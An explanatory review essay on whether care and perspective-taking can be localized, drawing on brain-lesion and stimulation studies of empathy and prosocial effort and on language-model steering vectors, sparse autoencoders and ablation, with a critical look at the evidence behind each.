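# Can care be localized? Evidence from selective social deficits in people and from steering language models

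## Care, perspective-taking and what localizing them would mean

Understanding other people and caring about them usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. One person reads others accurately, notices who is lonely or easily flattered, and uses that to take their money. Another often misjudges what others think and want. She hurts a friend without realizing it and is upset for days once someone explains. The primatologist Frans de Waal gave the financier Bernie Madoff as an example of the first pattern in a comment on the psychologist Daniel Batson's essay *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009). He wrote that Madoff could put himself in other people's shoes but had no emotional interest in them. The review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes something closer to the second pattern in autistic people, who may cause harm inadvertently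 because they find other people's behavior hard to interpret.

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, found both patterns in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies (antisocial conduct with callousness and shallow emotion) did not differ significantly from comparison boys at working out what others were thinking, but they reported less empathy for victims of aggression. Boys with autism had trouble working out what others were thinking, but reported about as much empathy for victims as the comparison boys did.

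Results like these suggest that care and perspective-taking depend on separate parts of the brain, so that an injury could take away one and leave the other. There is a similar idea about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers can make a model's answers more or less generous by altering its internal workings, which may suggest that they have found the part responsible for its considerate behavior. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what "care" and "perspective-taking" mean and on what would count as locating them.

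### Terms and measures

Care is the motivation to benefit other people, or to spare them harm, for their own sake. Someone who helps to look good or to earn a favor does not care in this sense. Moral concern is care expressed in judgments of right and wrong. Perspective-taking is working out what another person believes, intends or feels, and it requires no goodwill. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* (Stietz, Jauk and colleagues, 2019) notes that people use it to help others and also to manipulate them.

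| Term | Meaning | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Motivation to benefit others or spare them harm for their own sake | Costly choice: what a person gives up for someone else |
| Theory of mind | Inferring another's beliefs and intentions (a form of perspective-taking) | Performance task, such as a false-belief story |
| Cognitive empathy | Identifying what another person feels (also a form of perspective-taking) | Performance task, such as naming the emotion in a photograph |
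| Affective empathy | Having a feeling in response to another's feeling | Rating of one's own feeling during a task, or a questionnaire |
| Empathic concern | Warm, other-directed feeling for someone in need | Questionnaire or rating |
| Personal distress | One's own discomfort at another's suffering | Questionnaire or rating |

Researchers use these words in different ways. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, asked a panel of specialists to agree on a vocabulary, and 85% favored replacing "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", the general ability to attribute mental states. Much of the research on patients predates that advice and uses the older terms.

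Batson separates feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* they feel. A bystander can feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feeling to share. De Waal thinks that emotional resonance is basic to care and that another's trouble becomes partly one's own. The disagreement matters for localization because, if de Waal is right, damage to whatever lets people share feelings should also weaken care, while on Batson's view care could survive it.

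An experiment by Batson and three coworkers gives his side some support. Undergraduate women read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a small child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most similar to themselves, yet felt the least concern for her (4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy). So concern does not depend only on how similar someone seems to oneself. However, the women only reported their feelings and did not give anything up to help Kayla.

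Personal distress can also lead people to help. The psychologist Eric Stocks, in another comment on Batson's essay, observes that distress caught from a victim leads people to help mainly when they have no easier way to get rid of it. Helping is therefore better evidence of care when the helper could have walked away. Batson also cites an experiment by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help benefited the recipient in the short term but, for half of the participants, might harm the recipient in the long term. In that half, participants led to feel empathic concern helped less, as one would expect if they wanted the recipient to be well off.

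The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a common self-report questionnaire, has separate scales for empathic concern and personal distress. *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency* quotes an item from each: "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" for empathic concern, and "I tend to lose control during emergencies" for personal distress. Among 259 people in *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect*, the two scales correlated at only 0.33.

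Performance tasks have right answers. In the false-belief story that Jones and colleagues used, a boy and a girl have chocolate to share, and the boy hides it in his bag while the girl is out of sight. Participants are asked where she thinks it is. They then learn that she saw him through the window without his knowing, and are asked where he thinks she will look. The second question is harder because it concerns one person's belief about another person's belief.

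People's reports of their own cognitive empathy poorly predict their performance on behavioral tests of it. The review *Measures of empathy and compassion* cites a meta-analysis of 85 studies with 14,327 participants in which self-reports accounted for about 1% of the variance in test scores, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.1. The wording of questionnaires may be one reason. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* (Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin, 2017) reports a suggestion that items beginning "I try to" or "I tend to" measure the drive to understand others rather than the ability.

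The choice of measure can change a finding. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, gave 227 adults a questionnaire and the Multifaceted Empathy Test, in which participants choose the word that fits the emotion of a person in a photograph. People with more psychopathic traits described themselves as worse at cognitive empathy, but these traits had no association with scores on the photographs. The test's measure of affective empathy is still self-report, because participants rate from 0 to 9 how much they empathize with the person pictured.

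Care is harder to measure this way, because people can say they care when they don't. The boys in the study by Jones and colleagues rated on a four-point scale how much they would care if a victim felt bad, and they could give any answer they liked. Economic games put money at stake by letting participants share cash with another player, withhold it, or pay to penalize someone. Giving money to an anonymous stranger, when no one is watching and giving is easy to avoid, is about the closest a laboratory measure gets to care. We don't know how well these choices predict behavior outside the laboratory.

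### Four meanings of "localized"

A claim to have localized care in a brain region or in part of a language model could mean four different things.

Localizing care or perspective-taking to one part of a system could mean that information about it can be read out from that part. Brain scans give this kind of evidence. Stietz and colleagues report that sharing another person's pain is accompanied by activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, whereas reasoning about false beliefs is accompanied by activity in a different network, which includes the temporoparietal junction toward the back of the brain. But activity can accompany a process without contributing to it, just as a fuel gauge shows how much fuel a car has without helping the car run.

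Localization could mean that removing the part abolishes the behavior. This is stronger evidence because it concerns causes, but it has pitfalls, some of which *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* describes. Surviving circuits may take over, so that a region that normally contributes to the behavior appears unnecessary a year later. Damage can also disrupt distant regions, so the lost ability may have depended on tissue that the injury never touched.

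Localizing a behavior can also mean showing that activating a part produces it. A surgeon can stimulate brain tissue with a current, and a programmer can amplify a pattern inside a model. If the behavior appears, the part can trigger it, but the mechanism that produces it may be elsewhere. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* calls a lesion "sufficient" to impair a process, meaning that damage there is enough to cause the loss. Activity there may still not be enough to cause the behavior.

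Finally, the claim could mean that removing or activating the part changes only care, leaving memory, language, attention and perspective-taking as they were. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces this concern to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 distinguished whether a function depends on a particular region from whether that region is dedicated to the function. A region could be necessary both for care and for planning a meal. Researchers can never fully establish that nothing else changed, because they check only the abilities they thought to test.

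### Single and double dissociation

Psychologists who study brain injury often want to know whether two abilities rely on separate modules. A module is a component that does one job and that damage can remove without affecting the others. The simplest evidence for separate modules is a single dissociation, in which a patient has lost one ability and kept the other. This evidence is weak, as a small calculation shows.

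Suppose tasks A and B draw on the same resource, such as attention, and a healthy person has 100 units of it. Task A needs 50 units and task B needs 80. If an injury reduces a patient's supply to 60, she can still do A but fails B. She fails because B needs more of the shared resource, but her failure could be mistaken for the loss of a special faculty for B. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) makes the same point with running and walking. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, though both use the same legs and lungs.

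A second patient might show the reverse pattern, failing A but succeeding at B. If the two tasks share one resource, he must have fewer than 50 units to fail A and at least 80 to succeed at B. No number satisfies both conditions, so a shared resource cannot explain both patients. This combined pattern is called a double dissociation, in which ability A is impaired and B is spared after one lesion or in one group, and the reverse is true for another.

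The argument extends to graded scores, as long as having more of the resource never makes performance worse. If patient P outscores patient Q on task A, P must have more of the resource, and so must do at least as well as Q on task B. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a formal version of this result.

Graded scores can look like a double dissociation even when both tasks depend on a single resource, as Davies explains, drawing on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Suppose that as damage reduces this resource, performance on task A holds up at first and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. A patient with 60 units of the resource left might score 90 on A and 60 on B, and a patient with 20 units might score 5 on A and 20 on B. The first patient does better on A than on B, and the second does better on B than on A. But the first patient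 outscores the second on both tasks, so a single resource can account for all four scores. To rule out that explanation, each patient must outscore the other on one of the tasks.

In a classic example from memory research, the patient H.M. could repeat six digits in order after surgery on both temporal lobes, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. After a head injury, the patient K.F. could recall only the first of two digits, but learned new material normally. According to the leading theory of the 1960s, everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory. When Shallice first heard about K.F., he told his colleague that such a patient was theoretically impossible. Models with a second route into long-term memory replaced the theory.

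Even a clean double dissociation can be explained without a separate module for each task. Davies describes a case in which both tasks use the same two components in different proportions. For example, helping a stranger might take a little attention and a lot of sensitivity to reward, while a false-belief story takes the opposite mix. Partial damage to attention would then impair the story more than the helping, and partial damage to reward sensitivity would do the reverse. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can also arise in networks that have no modules. Davies therefore treats the step from double dissociation to modules as an inference to the best explanation, which better evidence can overturn.

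This inference also assumes that damage removes components from an otherwise normal system without adding any. That is plausible for an adult who has had a stroke, but less so for autism or psychopathy, where the brain may have developed differently from the start. Comparing those two groups therefore gives weaker evidence about the parts of a typical brain.

### How a lesion study works

In a lesion study, researchers recruit people with damage to a region of interest, confirm the site with a scan, and compare the patients' performance on tasks with that of healthy people of similar age and education. Damasceno (2010) writes in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* that researchers must also take into account the size and cause of the lesion.

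Brain injury may make patients tire easily or think more slowly wherever the damage lies, so comparing them with healthy controls is not enough to show that location matters. Teuber suggested that any sizeable lesion of the cortex might have two effects, a specific one that depends on its location and a general one that depends on its size. Many studies therefore include a second comparison group of patients with similarly extensive damage elsewhere. If only the patients with damage to the region of interest do badly, the location probably matters.

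Brain injuries occur by chance rather than by experimental assignment, so a patient may have differed from other people beforehand. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of earlier small strokes that no one had noticed. Similarly, if someone was already callous before an injury, researchers may wrongly attribute the callousness to the lesion unless relatives can describe the person's earlier personality.

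### Activations, steering vectors, features and ablation

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and researchers look for directions in that space that correlate with some property of the text or of the model's behavior.

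To make a steering vector, they collect one set of texts that show the property, *D*₊, and another that do not, *D*₋. They run both sets through the model, average the activations for each, and subtract. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula for this difference of means, which in shorter notation is

$$\mathbf{u} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{+} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{-}$$

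where **ā**₊ is the sum of the activations over all the texts in *D*₊, divided by the number of those texts, and **ā**₋ is the same average for *D*₋. While the model runs, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to its activations **h** at a chosen layer:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}$$

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. For example, in two dimensions, if activations average (3, 1) on generous texts and (1, 1) on selfish texts, the steering vector is (2, 0), and adding it with α = 1 moves an activation of (1, 4) to (3, 4).

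*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one variant of steering that uses a single pair of contrasting prompts and another that averages over many pairs. In a third variant, researchers train a simple classifier on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to tell true answers from false ones. They then shift the activations of only the most predictive heads, using the readout test to decide where to try the activation test.

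The subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two sets. If the generous texts are also longer or more polite, the vector will reflect length and politeness too. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) handles a simple case of this in multiple-choice questions by randomizing which letter marks the desired answer, since otherwise the vector might only make the model prefer "A". Adding any vector of the same magnitude might also change behavior, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of equal magnitude as a control.

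Making a steering vector requires choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and *f*ᵢ is the weight on that feature for the given token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many weights at once, so only a few are above zero for any token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where its weight is highest, or have another model do this. They can then raise the weight to amplify the feature, or set it to zero.

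A feature's label is an interpretation, so a feature labeled "kindness" may respond to descriptions of kind acts, or to the language of greeting cards, without making the model's choices any kinder. Establishing whether it affects those choices requires intervening on the feature and checking what else changes.

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a network by setting it to zero or replacing its activations with their average, then see which behaviors fail. They can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the activation vector unchanged. Steering with a negative α instead pushes the activations toward the opposite of the property, so it may produce hostility where ablation would produce indifference. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* notes that most lesion research, on brains as well as in the laboratory, has disturbed one element at a time. If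 two elements can each do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time will miss both.

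## Frontal lesions that separate understanding feelings from sharing them

Someone may understand that a colleague is grieving and feel nothing, or feel low in the colleague's company without working out why. Whether brain damage can produce these two conditions separately depends on how understanding a feeling (cognitive empathy) relates to sharing it (affective empathy). If people have to catch an emotion before they can interpret it, an injury that stopped them from catching emotions would also impair their understanding. If the two processes are independent, an injury could remove either one and spare the other. Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, in *Two systems for empathy* (2009), compared these predictions in 30 people with brain damage and concluded that the two systems are separate.

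### Patients, tasks and lesion maps

Eleven of the patients had damage mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage mainly in the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. The comparison groups were 11 patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and 34 healthy people. Head injuries caused the damage in 20 of the 30 patients, and tumors or strokes caused it in the rest.

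The researchers chose the inferior frontal gyrus because of its link to mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. They suspected that a similar matching process lets people catch emotions. They expected vmPFC damage to impair people's ability to understand other minds instead.

Everyone filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. The cognitive score was the average of its perspective-taking scale and its fantasy scale, which measures how readily people imagine themselves into novels and films. The emotional score was the average of its empathic concern and personal distress scales. Each scale ran from −14 to +14.

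Two further tasks had right answers. One used eight false-belief stories of the harder kind, in which participants had to say what one character thinks another believes. In the other, participants chose which of two words fitted the emotion in each of 52 photographs of eyes. The researchers treated the stories as a measure of cognitive empathy and the photographs as a measure of emotional empathy.

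The vmPFC patients did worse than every other group on the cognitive scales and on the stories. The inferior frontal patients did worse than the healthy and non-frontal groups on the emotional scales and on the photographs. When the researchers combined the measures into one cognitive and one emotional index, the vmPFC group scored lower than the inferior frontal group on the cognitive index and higher on the emotional one, as a double dissociation requires. The interaction between lesion site and type of empathy was significant (p = 0.001) and remained so after separate adjustments for age, education, verbal ability, lesion size and depression.

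To map the deficits more finely, the researchers used Brodmann areas, numbered regions of cortex that differ in their cell layers. Seven patients scored at least one standard deviation below average on the cognitive index, five of them from the vmPFC group. Six did so on the emotional index, four of them from the inferior frontal group. For each of 24 areas, the researchers tested whether damage was more common among the low scorers on each index than among the other patients. Poor cognitive scores were associated with damage to areas 10 and 11, in the vmPFC, and poor emotional scores with damage to area 44, in the inferior frontal gyrus.

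### How well the numbers support the split

Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues call areas 10 and 11 "necessary" for cognitive empathy, but their data don't support so strong a claim. Six of the 11 vmPFC patients and four of the eight inferior frontal patients did not score low enough to count as impaired. The researchers also tested 24 areas against two indices, and two or three of those 48 comparisons would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance. The three that passed are where the researchers had predicted, so chance is not the obvious explanation, but the map is based on just 13 low scores.

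The evidence for the crossing pattern is also weaker in one direction than in the other. The inferior frontal patients clearly outscored the vmPFC patients on the false-belief stories and the cognitive scales. They scored lower than the vmPFC patients on the emotional scales, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). On the photographs, the paper reports that they scored below the healthy and non-frontal groups, but it does not report a significant difference from the vmPFC patients. They scored significantly below the vmPFC group only on the combined index.

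The average questionnaire scores raise a further problem.

| Scale | vmPFC damage (11) | Inferior frontal damage (8) | Damage outside the frontal lobes (11) | Healthy (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | −2.50 | 5.62 | 2.60 | 5.10 |
| Fantasy | −3.88 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Empathic concern | 2.88 | 6.32 | 3.20 | 6.00 |
| Personal distress | 2.38 | 0.09 | −5.40 | −0.50 |

The inferior frontal patients are supposed to have lost emotional empathy, but their scores for concern and distress average 3.2, compared with 2.8 for healthy people. The paper marks their personal distress as significantly different from all other groups, although 0.09 lies between the scores of the healthy and vmPFC groups. That figure is probably a misprint. If it is the only misprint, these patients reported unusual levels of personal distress and ordinary empathic concern.

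A double dissociation also requires the spared ability to be reasonably intact. The vmPFC patients did not differ significantly from healthy people on the emotional scales, but they scored about three points lower on empathic concern, roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 11 people with 34 would miss a true difference of that size more than half the time. The patients with damage outside the frontal lobes reported almost equally low concern, so brain injury in general may be responsible. Across all four groups, the differences in concern were not significant (p = 0.08). Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of frontal damage may have had some effect on both kinds of empathy, but their groups were too small to show it. They also allow that the two systems may partly overlap.

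Self-report makes it even harder to judge whether an ability was spared. Clements, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025) note in *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* that brain-injured people consistently report fewer problems with empathy than their friends and relatives do. A patient with poor insight may describe himself as he was before the injury. This matters little when patients report a deficit, as the vmPFC group did on perspective-taking, but patients who rate their concern for others as normal could still have lost some of it.

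### What the tasks measured

The labels "cognitive" and "emotional" obscure what the two tasks with right answers measured. Choosing the word that describes the expression in a pair of eyes tests cognitive empathy, because a person can do it without feeling anything. Both tasks therefore measured perspective-taking, one about beliefs and the other about feelings.

This leaves the questionnaire as the only evidence about sharing feelings, and Clements and colleagues point out that none of its items measures this. Empathic concern and personal distress may result from sharing an emotion, but neither is the same as sharing it. The scales were also supposed to match particular tasks, but empathic concern had essentially no correlation with scores on the photographs (0.02), and perspective-taking correlated only weakly with scores on the false-belief stories (0.20).

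The better-supported finding is that damage to different parts of the frontal lobes can impair reasoning about beliefs and reading emotions from eyes to different degrees. Both abilities are part of perspective-taking, which other lesion studies divide differently. *"Affective Theory of Mind" and the Function of the Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Kosakowski and Saxe, 2018) reviews earlier work by Shamay-Tsoory's group, in which people with damage to the right vmPFC had trouble detecting sarcasm and noticing when someone had unintentionally said something hurtful. A follow-up with the same patients measured their understanding of emotions directly and found it selectively impaired. Damage to the temporoparietal junction made people worse at false-belief tasks.

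On that evidence, the vmPFC matters for understanding feelings and the temporoparietal junction for understanding beliefs. The 2009 study, however, links the vmPFC to understanding beliefs and reports intact emotion recognition after vmPFC damage. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict, since working out that a remark has hurt someone requires more than matching a word to a pair of eyes. The 2009 data also suggest that belief reasoning depends on regions further back in the brain. Seven comparison patients with damage in and around the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the temporal lobe, also did poorly on the false-belief stories when analyzed separately.

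Other findings suggest that vmPFC damage impairs more than cognition. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, cite studies in which patients with this damage had trouble recognizing fear and disgust in faces and emotion in voices. These patients also showed weaker bodily arousal when looking at pictures of people in pain. Kosakowski and Saxe describe a study of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys frontal and temporal tissue, in which damage to the right vmPFC was associated with unusually weak emotional responses to victims of deliberate harm, even though the patients understood that the harm was deliberate. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the 2009 study, although dementia damages more of the brain than a single lesion does.

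The perspective-taking scale covers what people try to do, so a low score could mean that vmPFC patients can't see things from someone else's point of view or that they don't try. Scheffer and colleagues gave 13 vmPFC patients repeated choices between describing a pictured child refugee's appearance and concentrating on what the child felt. The vmPFC patients chose the child's feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. The groups also did not differ when they chose between judging their own reaction to a picture and judging another person's. These results suggest that reluctance is not the main problem, at least in a laboratory, though the researchers did not test how accurately these patients understood others. With groups this small, the study could detect only fairly large differences.

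### Testing the inferior frontal gyrus by stimulation

Researchers can avoid relying on chance injuries by passing a weak current through the scalps of healthy volunteers. The current makes a patch of cortex temporarily more or less excitable, so researchers can compare each person with and without stimulation.

In *The Effect of High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2018) stimulated the right inferior frontal gyrus in 23 adults, who then took the Multifaceted Empathy Test. Current that should suppress the region lowered accuracy at naming emotions in photographs from 92.6% to 90.8%. It had no significant effect on how strongly participants said they shared the emotions (4.5 out of 9, compared with 4.7 after sham stimulation). The researchers concluded that the region plays a key role in cognitive empathy. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2009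 result comes from different labels. In both studies, disrupting the inferior frontal gyrus made people worse at identifying emotions from pictures, which the 2009 team called emotional empathy and the 2018 team called cognitive empathy. The drop in accuracy in the 2018 study was also tiny, less than one photograph in 40.

In *A causal and dissociable role for the right inferior frontal gyrus*, De Lillo, Korpal and colleagues (2026) applied electrical current to the brains of 52 young adults while they rated, from 0 to 100, how much pain people in photographs were feeling. The photographs showed either physical injuries or social pain, such as rejection or humiliation. The current targeted the right inferior frontal gyrus in half of the participants and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above the vmPFC, in the other half. Each person had one session of real stimulation and one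 of sham stimulation, which lasted 40 seconds.

When the current excited the inferior frontal gyrus, the average rating of social pain fell from 55.8 to 50.3, while that of physical pain rose from 60.1 to 63.6. Both should have risen if the region amplified empathy in general. Ratings also rose for the matching pictures in which nobody was hurt, from 5.1 to 6.9. De Lillo and colleagues therefore suggest that the current may have made people more alert to possible harm, such as a sharp object near a hand, rather than more empathic. Stimulating the dorsomedial region did not change the ratings. The team had enough participants to detect a large difference between the two sites, but did not choose the sample size to test the more complicated interaction it found (p = 0.04), so this result needs replication. Participants were also estimating someone else's pain, and could give a high rating without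 feeling any distress.

### The insula and brain injury more broadly

The insula, a fold of cortex next to the inferior frontal gyrus, is the other main candidate for affective empathy. The two regions often become active together, and damage can easily reach both. *Acute lesions that impair affective empathy* (Leigh, Oishi and colleagues, 2013) studied 27 people after strokes in the right hemisphere. According to the review *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors*, the study linked impaired empathy to damage in the front part of the insula and in the temporal pole, the tip of the temporal lobe. Every patient with impaired empathy also had trouble understanding emotion in tone of voice, but some patients with that trouble had normal empathy. The label "affective empathy" is also misleading here, because the study defines it as making inferences about how another person feels.

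A smaller study by Holtmann and coworkers included 20 people with insula damage from strokes. According to Clements and colleagues, the patients shared others' negative emotions less than usual when those emotions were mild, but responded normally when they were intense. This looks more like a raised threshold for sharing emotions than a loss of the ability to share them. Hillis (2018), in *Neuroimaging of Affective Empathy and Emotional Communication*, introduces a collection of studies on affective empathy and observes that their results do not converge on a single anatomical model.

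The meta-analysis by Clements and colleagues is the broadest source, combining 29 studies that compare self-reported empathy in adults with brain injuries and in healthy people. It measures each difference with Hedges' *g*, the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, and treats empathic concern and personal distress separately from affective empathy.

| Measure | Studies | Difference from healthy people (*g*) | Patients with low scores | Healthy people with low scores |
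|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 19 | −0.68 | 31% | 12% |
| Affective empathy | 12 | −0.43 | 35% | 20% |
| Empathic concern | 17 | −0.38 | 22% | 15% |
| Personal distress | 10 | −0.08 (not significant) | 15% | 11% |

Brain injury thus tends to reduce both kinds of empathy, although most patients do not score low on either. The percentages rest partly on simulated scores, because few studies published the necessary numbers. We can't tell from these averages how often deficits are selective, because they would be the same if every patient lost a little of both kinds or if some lost only cognitive empathy and others only affective empathy. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring both kinds in the same people, which only six of the 29 studies did.

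When Clements and colleagues grouped the studies by the site of the damage, the results resembled a double dissociation. Frontal damage was associated with a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (−1.43) than in empathic concern (−0.47), while insula damage was associated with a larger deficit in concern (−1.55) than in cognitive empathy (−0.80). This pattern supports separate systems more than the overall averages do. However, each figure comes from only three or four studies, many of which recruited patients because researchers expected their injuries to impair empathy. The differences between sites were also not significant for cognitive empathy, and insula patients had sizeable deficits on both measures.

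### Empathy scores and care

Even if larger studies confirmed the 2009 split, it would separate two forms of empathy rather than perspective-taking from care. None of the tasks gave participants a chance to help anyone or asked them to give anything up. How well a patient follows a false-belief story or reads expressions in people's eyes may not predict whether they would give up an afternoon to help a neighbor.

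The 2009 study reveals least about empathic concern, the measure closest to care. Its four groups did not differ significantly on this measure, and the inferior frontal patients, who supposedly had the emotional deficit, reported as much concern as healthy people. The insula results are more suggestive, but they also rely on self-report. The review *Loss of empathy in stroke* reports that relatives of patients who have lost empathy often call them selfish and unconcerned about other people's distress. This complaint is about care, and testing it requires giving patients a choice in which helping someone else means giving something up.

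## Prefrontal and amygdala damage and the willingness to help others

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) let people with brain damage choose between resting and squeezing a handle to earn money for a stranger. Twenty-five of the patients had damage to the vmPFC and 15 had damage elsewhere. Bleeding around the brain had caused most of the injuries, at least two years before the experiment. Forty healthy people of similar age also took part.

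### Working for a stranger

Each participant first squeezed the handle as hard as possible so that the researchers could adjust the task to their strength. On each of 150 trials, the participant then chose between resting for one credit and squeezing at 30% to 70% of full strength for two to ten credits. To earn the larger reward, they had to hold the force for one second out of three. The credits became money for the participant, up to £5, on half of the trials and money for someone else on the other half.

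The researchers wanted participants to believe the other person was real but have no reason to impress or repay that person. They introduced each participant to a stranger at a doorway, where neither spoke and the participant saw only the stranger's gloved hand waving. They also told participants that the stranger would not know about the squeezing task. The stranger was working with the researchers, but no participant reported doubting that the choices affected someone. Helping was anonymous and easy to refuse, and the squeezing made it tiring, as a good test of care requires.

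The vmPFC patients earned 27% fewer credits for the stranger than healthy people did, and 24% fewer than patients with damage elsewhere. They earned about as much for themselves as either group. The stranger earned less partly because the vmPFC patients chose to work for the stranger less often, and partly because they sometimes agreed to work and then did not squeeze hard enough. They succeeded on 95% of their attempts for themselves but only 87% of their attempts for the stranger, whereas healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time for both. Weakness cannot explain this, since the same patients managed the same forces when working for themselves. Lockwood and colleagues call the pattern "superficial prosociality". However, the difference in force was statistically clear only in comparison with healthy people, so brain injury in general may have contributed to it.

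### How effort reduces the value of a reward

Someone who turns down an offer may find the effort too unpleasant, or may simply be choosing erratically. To separate these possibilities, Lockwood and colleagues fitted 12 mathematical models to the choices. In the model that fitted best, the cost of effort grows with its square. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* gives the formula, which with Lockwood's symbol *K* is

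$$SV = R - K E^2$$

where *SV* is the subjective value of the offer, *R* is the number of credits and *E* is the effort level, from 2 (30% of full strength) to 6 (70%). *K* measures how strongly effort reduces the value of the reward, and each person has one *K* for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. Resting is always worth one credit, so the probability of choosing to work is

$$P(\text{work}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, SV}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\beta\, SV}}$$

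where a higher β means more consistent choices.

Suppose the offer is six credits for squeezing at half strength, which is effort level 4, so *E*² is 16. If a patient with damage outside the vmPFC has a *K* of 0.2 for the stranger's rewards, the offer is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 credits to her, and she will usually accept. Lockwood and colleagues found that *K* for the stranger's rewards was on average 2.18 times as high in vmPFC patients as in patients with damage elsewhere. If *K* is 2.18 times 0.2, the offer is worth about −1 credit, so resting is better. For patients' own rewards, the ratio was only 1.02. The table applies both ratios to invented starting values, with β set to 1.

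| Who gets the money | Site of damage | *K* | Value of the offer | Chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Outside the vmPFC | 0.200 | 2.8 | 86% |
| Stranger | vmPFC | 0.436 | −1.0 | 12% |
| Participant | Outside the vmPFC | 0.150 | 3.6 | 93% |
| Participant | vmPFC | 0.153 | 3.6 | 93% |

The published ratios are imprecise. A rough calculation from their standard errors puts the true ratio between about 1.1 and 4.2 for the stranger's rewards, and between about 0.5 and 2 for people's own rewards. The study therefore can't show that vmPFC damage leaves people's willingness to work for themselves unchanged. It does show that the damage affects work for a stranger more, a difference that was significant against both comparison groups (p = 0.002 in each case).

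### Is it only a loss of motivation?

All three groups discounted the stranger's rewards more steeply than their own, as healthy people also did in *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*. If money for a stranger is a weak incentive for everyone, a mild general loss of motivation might stop people from working for a stranger while they still work for themselves, even without a specific loss of care for others.

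Two findings count against a general loss of motivation as the explanation. The vmPFC patients did not differ from the other groups on a questionnaire about apathy. Stronger evidence comes from patients with damage to the inner surface of the vmPFC, where the two hemispheres face each other. They were less willing to work for the stranger but more willing to work for themselves, and a general loss of motivation would have reduced their willingness to do either.

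But the damage affected more than helping. Healthy people accepted 92% of the easiest offers and 64% of the hardest, whereas vmPFC patients accepted 81% and 63%. The patients' choices depended less on effort, whoever received the money. Patients with damage to certain parts of the vmPFC also responded less to larger rewards. In Teuber's terms, the region seems necessary for normal helping but not dedicated to it.

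The kind of benefit may matter too. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, participants worked to reduce electric shocks to themselves or to another person, rather than to earn money. A patient who won't squeeze a handle to earn a stranger a few pence might still do it to prevent the stranger's pain, a possibility that Lockwood's experiment did not test.

### Medial and lateral damage

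To find out which parts of the vmPFC mattered, Lockwood and colleagues took each small volume of the brain in which at least five patients had damage and compared those patients with all the others. Across 45 patients, including five left out of the group comparisons, damage to medial areas 14 and 25 was associated with less helping. Among the 25 vmPFC patients alone, damage to area 13, which is further out to the side, was associated with more willingness to work for the stranger and less willingness to work for oneself.

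Patients with lateral vmPFC damage helped more only in comparison with other vmPFC patients, many of whom probably had damage in the medial areas associated with less helping. The difference may therefore partly reflect reduced helping among patients with medial damage. It does not show that lateral damage makes people more helpful than they were before, or that the lateral vmPFC normally restrains helping.

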